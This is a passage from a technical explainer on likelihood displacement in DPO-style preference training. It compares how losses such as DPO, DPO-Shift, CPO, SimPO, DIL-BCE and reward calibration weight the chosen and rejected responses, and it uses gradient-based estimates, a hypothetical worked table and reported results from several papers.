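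This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper also reports that DPO raised the chosen log-probability on Mistral. If it did, the other losses had no fall to stop. DPO clearly lowered the chosen log-probability for Llama-3 8B. Yuan and colleagues plot the same nine losses for that model, but they don't say whether the log-probability of the chosen summaries rose or fell under each one. The GSM8K runs by Pang and colleagues are better evidence that an NLL term can stop the fall, because adding one there turned a fall into a rise.

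### How the extra push works

Let $a$ be the weight a loss puts on raising the chosen log-probability and $b$ the weight it puts on lowering the rejected one. DPO always has $a = b$. For a small gradient step on one pair, the earlier estimate becomes

$$
\text{chosen change} \propto a\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - b\, g^+ \cdot g^-, \qquad \text{rejected change} \propto a\, g^+ \cdot g^- - b\lVert g^- \rVert^2 .
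$$

Let $c$ be the cosine between the two gradients, as before, and $L$ the length of the rejected gradient divided by that of the chosen one. When $c$ is positive, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise if

$$
cL \;\le\; \frac{a}{b} \;\le\; \frac{L}{c}.
$$

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this range the disentanglement band. Both responses lose probability below the band and gain it above. The band narrows as the two responses' gradients align. Its upper limit is four times its lower limit when the cosine between the gradients is 0.5, but 1.11 times when the cosine is 0.95.

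Take a hypothetical pair with a cosine of 0.85 and a rejected gradient 30% longer than the chosen one. The band runs from 1.11 to 1.53, so DPO's ratio of 1 lies just below it. The table gives the changes from one step, in arbitrary units:

| Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Chosen change | Rejected change | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (DPO) | -0.11 | -0.59 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.01 | -0.42 | 0.42 |
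| 1 | 0.75 | +0.17 | -0.16 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.26 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.90 | +0.52 | 0.38 |

A modest change to the weights in the loss stops the preferred response's probability from falling, and the gap between the preferred and rejected responses still widens almost as much. A larger change makes the rejected response more likely as well.

Beta multiplies both weights, so changing it leaves their ratio at 1. *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports DPO runs at four betas from 0.02 to 0.2 that fit this. The chosen log-probability ended below its reference value in every run, though by less at higher betas.

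An NLL term adds only to the chosen response's weight, and the amount depends on whether the software sums the term over the response's tokens or averages it. With beta at 0.1 and a margin of zero, the DPO part of the loss gives each response a weight of 0.05. If the software sums an NLL term with a weight of 1, the term adds 1 to the chosen weight, and the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight is 21. If the software averages the term over a 40-token summary, the term adds only 0.025, and the ratio is 1.5. For the hypothetical pair, the summed version would be far above the band and the averaged version just inside it.

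The ratio also rises during training, because the DPO weights shrink as the margin grows but the NLL weight doesn't. At a margin of 3, the ratio for the averaged version is about 6. An NLL term that suits the start of a run can therefore raise the probability of both responses later.

DPOP, which *Smaug* proposed as a remedy for the fall, avoids this by adding its penalty only while the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. When the penalty applies, it makes the chosen response's weight more than 50 times the rejected one's at the setting Yuan and colleagues used.

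SPPO's weights depend on how far each response is from its target. If the targets were +1,000 and -1,000 and both log-probabilities were -130, the distances would be 1,130 and 870, a ratio of 1.3. This ratio is inside the band for the hypothetical pair, which is consistent with SPPO raising the probability of the chosen summaries and lowering that of the rejected ones.

R-DPO and the original form of IPO give the chosen and rejected responses equal weight. Losses that average log-probabilities over tokens, such as SimPO and TRL's version of IPO, weight each response in inverse proportion to its length, so the chosen response gets the larger weight only when it is shorter.

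### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. The margin inside the loss becomes

$$
\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)},
$$

and the ratio of the weights becomes $1/f$.

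The loss now rises when both responses lose the same amount of log-probability. In the worked example at the start, the chosen response lost 10 and the rejected one lost 40, for a margin of 3. With $f$ at 0.75, the modified margin is 2. If both responses lose another 10, the DPO margin stays at 3, but the modified margin drops to 1.75.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback and, separately, on Capybara, another preference dataset. Both models had already had supervised fine-tuning on general chat data. For Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, they plot the distribution of log-probabilities on held-out pairs before and after training. Before DPO, most chosen and rejected responses had log-probabilities near the top of the range. After DPO, far fewer of either kind did. Some lower regions gained responses, and the average log-probability fell for both kinds.

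They then trained with fixed values of $f$ from 0.5 to 0.99. Smaller values left the chosen responses with more probability at the end of training. The rejected responses also kept more probability than under DPO, and the margins fell, with more of them below zero. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs fell steadily as $f$ decreased. At 0.9 and 0.95, the chosen responses were clearly more likely than under DPO, while the margin and accuracy were almost the same.

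Even with the weight at 0.99, the distribution of chosen log-probabilities was visibly higher than under DPO, and the margin barely changed. A 1% change in one weight can have this effect because pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one, which nearly cancels the upward push on the chosen response. If the upward push is 1.00 and this side effect is 1.05, the net change is -0.05. Reducing the side effect by 1% makes the net change about -0.04, so the fall is about a fifth smaller.

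The only figures for the size of the effect are perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means more likely text. On held-out chosen responses from UltraFeedback, perplexity was 4.5 with $f$ at 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO. These values correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.22 and 0.05, a difference of about 145 in log-probability for a 100-token response.

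That difference is larger than the whole fall in any of the Zephyr logs. DPO may have lowered the probability of the chosen responses unusually far in this run. Or, if the figure is an average of each response's perplexity, a few very unlikely responses could account for much of the difference. Without the same measurement for the starting model, we can't tell whether a setting of 0.95 stopped the fall or only reduced it.

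The method relies on the two gradients pointing in similar directions. Yang and colleagues checked this on the held-out UltraFeedback pairs, using the fine-tuned Llama 3 before preference training. The gradients had a positive inner product for 71% of pairs. For the other 29%, lowering the probability of the rejected response raises that of the chosen one, so weakening that part of the update makes the chosen response's probability rise less.

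Lowering $f$ steadily from 1 to 0.75 during training gave a better balance between accuracy and chosen log-probability than keeping it at 0.75 throughout. A fixed value of 1.05, which pushes the rejected response down harder than DPO does, soon made Llama 3 produce unreadable text.

### Curves from 2026

Chen and colleagues compared a wider range of losses on Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Training lasted one epoch with a batch size of 32, and the learning rate was the same for every loss on a given model. They plot the log-probabilities of both responses over training and describe the directions in words:

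| Loss | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Both fall | Both fall |
| IPO | Both fall | Both fall |
| SimPO | Mixed | Both fall |
| TI-DPO, which weights tokens by importance | – | Both fall |
| CPO | Both rise | Both tend to rise |

CPO's results agree with those on TL;DR. Its NLL term kept the chosen responses from losing probability, but the rejected responses gained probability too, which confirms the drawback. On the smaller Pythia model, the ratio of CPO's weights often reached or exceeded the upper edge of the band, where the estimate predicts that both probabilities will rise.

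Chen and colleagues report that the falls were more pronounced on the larger Pythia model. But they trained it with QLoRA instead of updating all the weights, and used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, about 170 times the smaller model's. The difference may therefore have little to do with model size. For Qwen2.5 7B, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, they describe only a gradual decline in the chosen log-probability under DPO.

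### Separate terms for the two responses

Another group of losses scores each response on its own instead of through a shared margin. One of them, DIL-BCE, is

$$
\log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta^+}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{\Delta^-}\right),
$$

where $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities from the reference model. The weights are $\sigma(-\Delta^+)$ and $\sigma(\Delta^-)$. Both are 0.5 at the start, so the first steps push equally hard on the two responses, as DPO's do. But if both responses then lose 2, the chosen weight rises to 0.88 and the rejected weight drops to 0.12, a ratio of about 7. A joint fall therefore strengthens the push against any further fall. This may explain why Chen and colleagues often saw the chosen response hold steady only after an initial phase.

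On Mistral 7B, the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grew under both DPO and DIL-BCE. DPO lowered the probability of both responses, while DIL-BCE lowered that of the rejected response without strongly affecting the chosen one.

The DPO run in that comparison may not be typical. After one epoch of DPO, their Mistral model's score on the ARC science questions fell from 60.3% to 22.7%, about what guessing would give. Yet a two-epoch DPO run scored slightly above the starting model on average across six benchmarks. If the plotted curves come from the one-epoch run, they are weak evidence about ordinary DPO on Mistral.

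Separate terms also don't guarantee that the model will keep the chosen response's probability steady while lowering the rejected one's. DDRO, a related loss, starts with equal weights too, but on Pythia 2.8B its ratio moved visibly outside the band and the model didn't achieve this result.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Chen and colleagues also propose a correction, reward calibration, that developers can add to any of these losses. At each step, it uses the last layer of the model or its adapter to estimate the lengths of the two gradients, then rescales the two weights so that their ratio, $a/b$, equals $L$. Yuan and colleagues suggested the same balance in 2024, when they proposed dividing each gradient by its length.

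With that ratio, the chosen response's change is proportional to $1 - c$, which is never negative, so a small step on one pair can't lower that response's probability. But the gap between the two responses also widens less than with DPO. For the hypothetical pair, the chosen response would gain 0.17 and the rejected one would lose 0.22, so the gap would widen by 0.39 instead of 0.48, about 18% less.

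In the Pythia runs, calibration more often kept the probability of chosen responses level or slightly rising while that of rejected responses fell. The margin still grew, though sometimes by less than without calibration. On Qwen2.5 7B, calibration made the chosen log-probability under DPO more stable and preserved the margin. It had little effect on DIL-BCE, which was already fairly stable.

With calibration, CPO on Mistral 7B still lowered the probability of both responses together for short stretches. The guarantee covers a small gradient step on a single pair, but the runs used AdamW on batches of 32 pairs and smoothed the estimated ratios over many steps.
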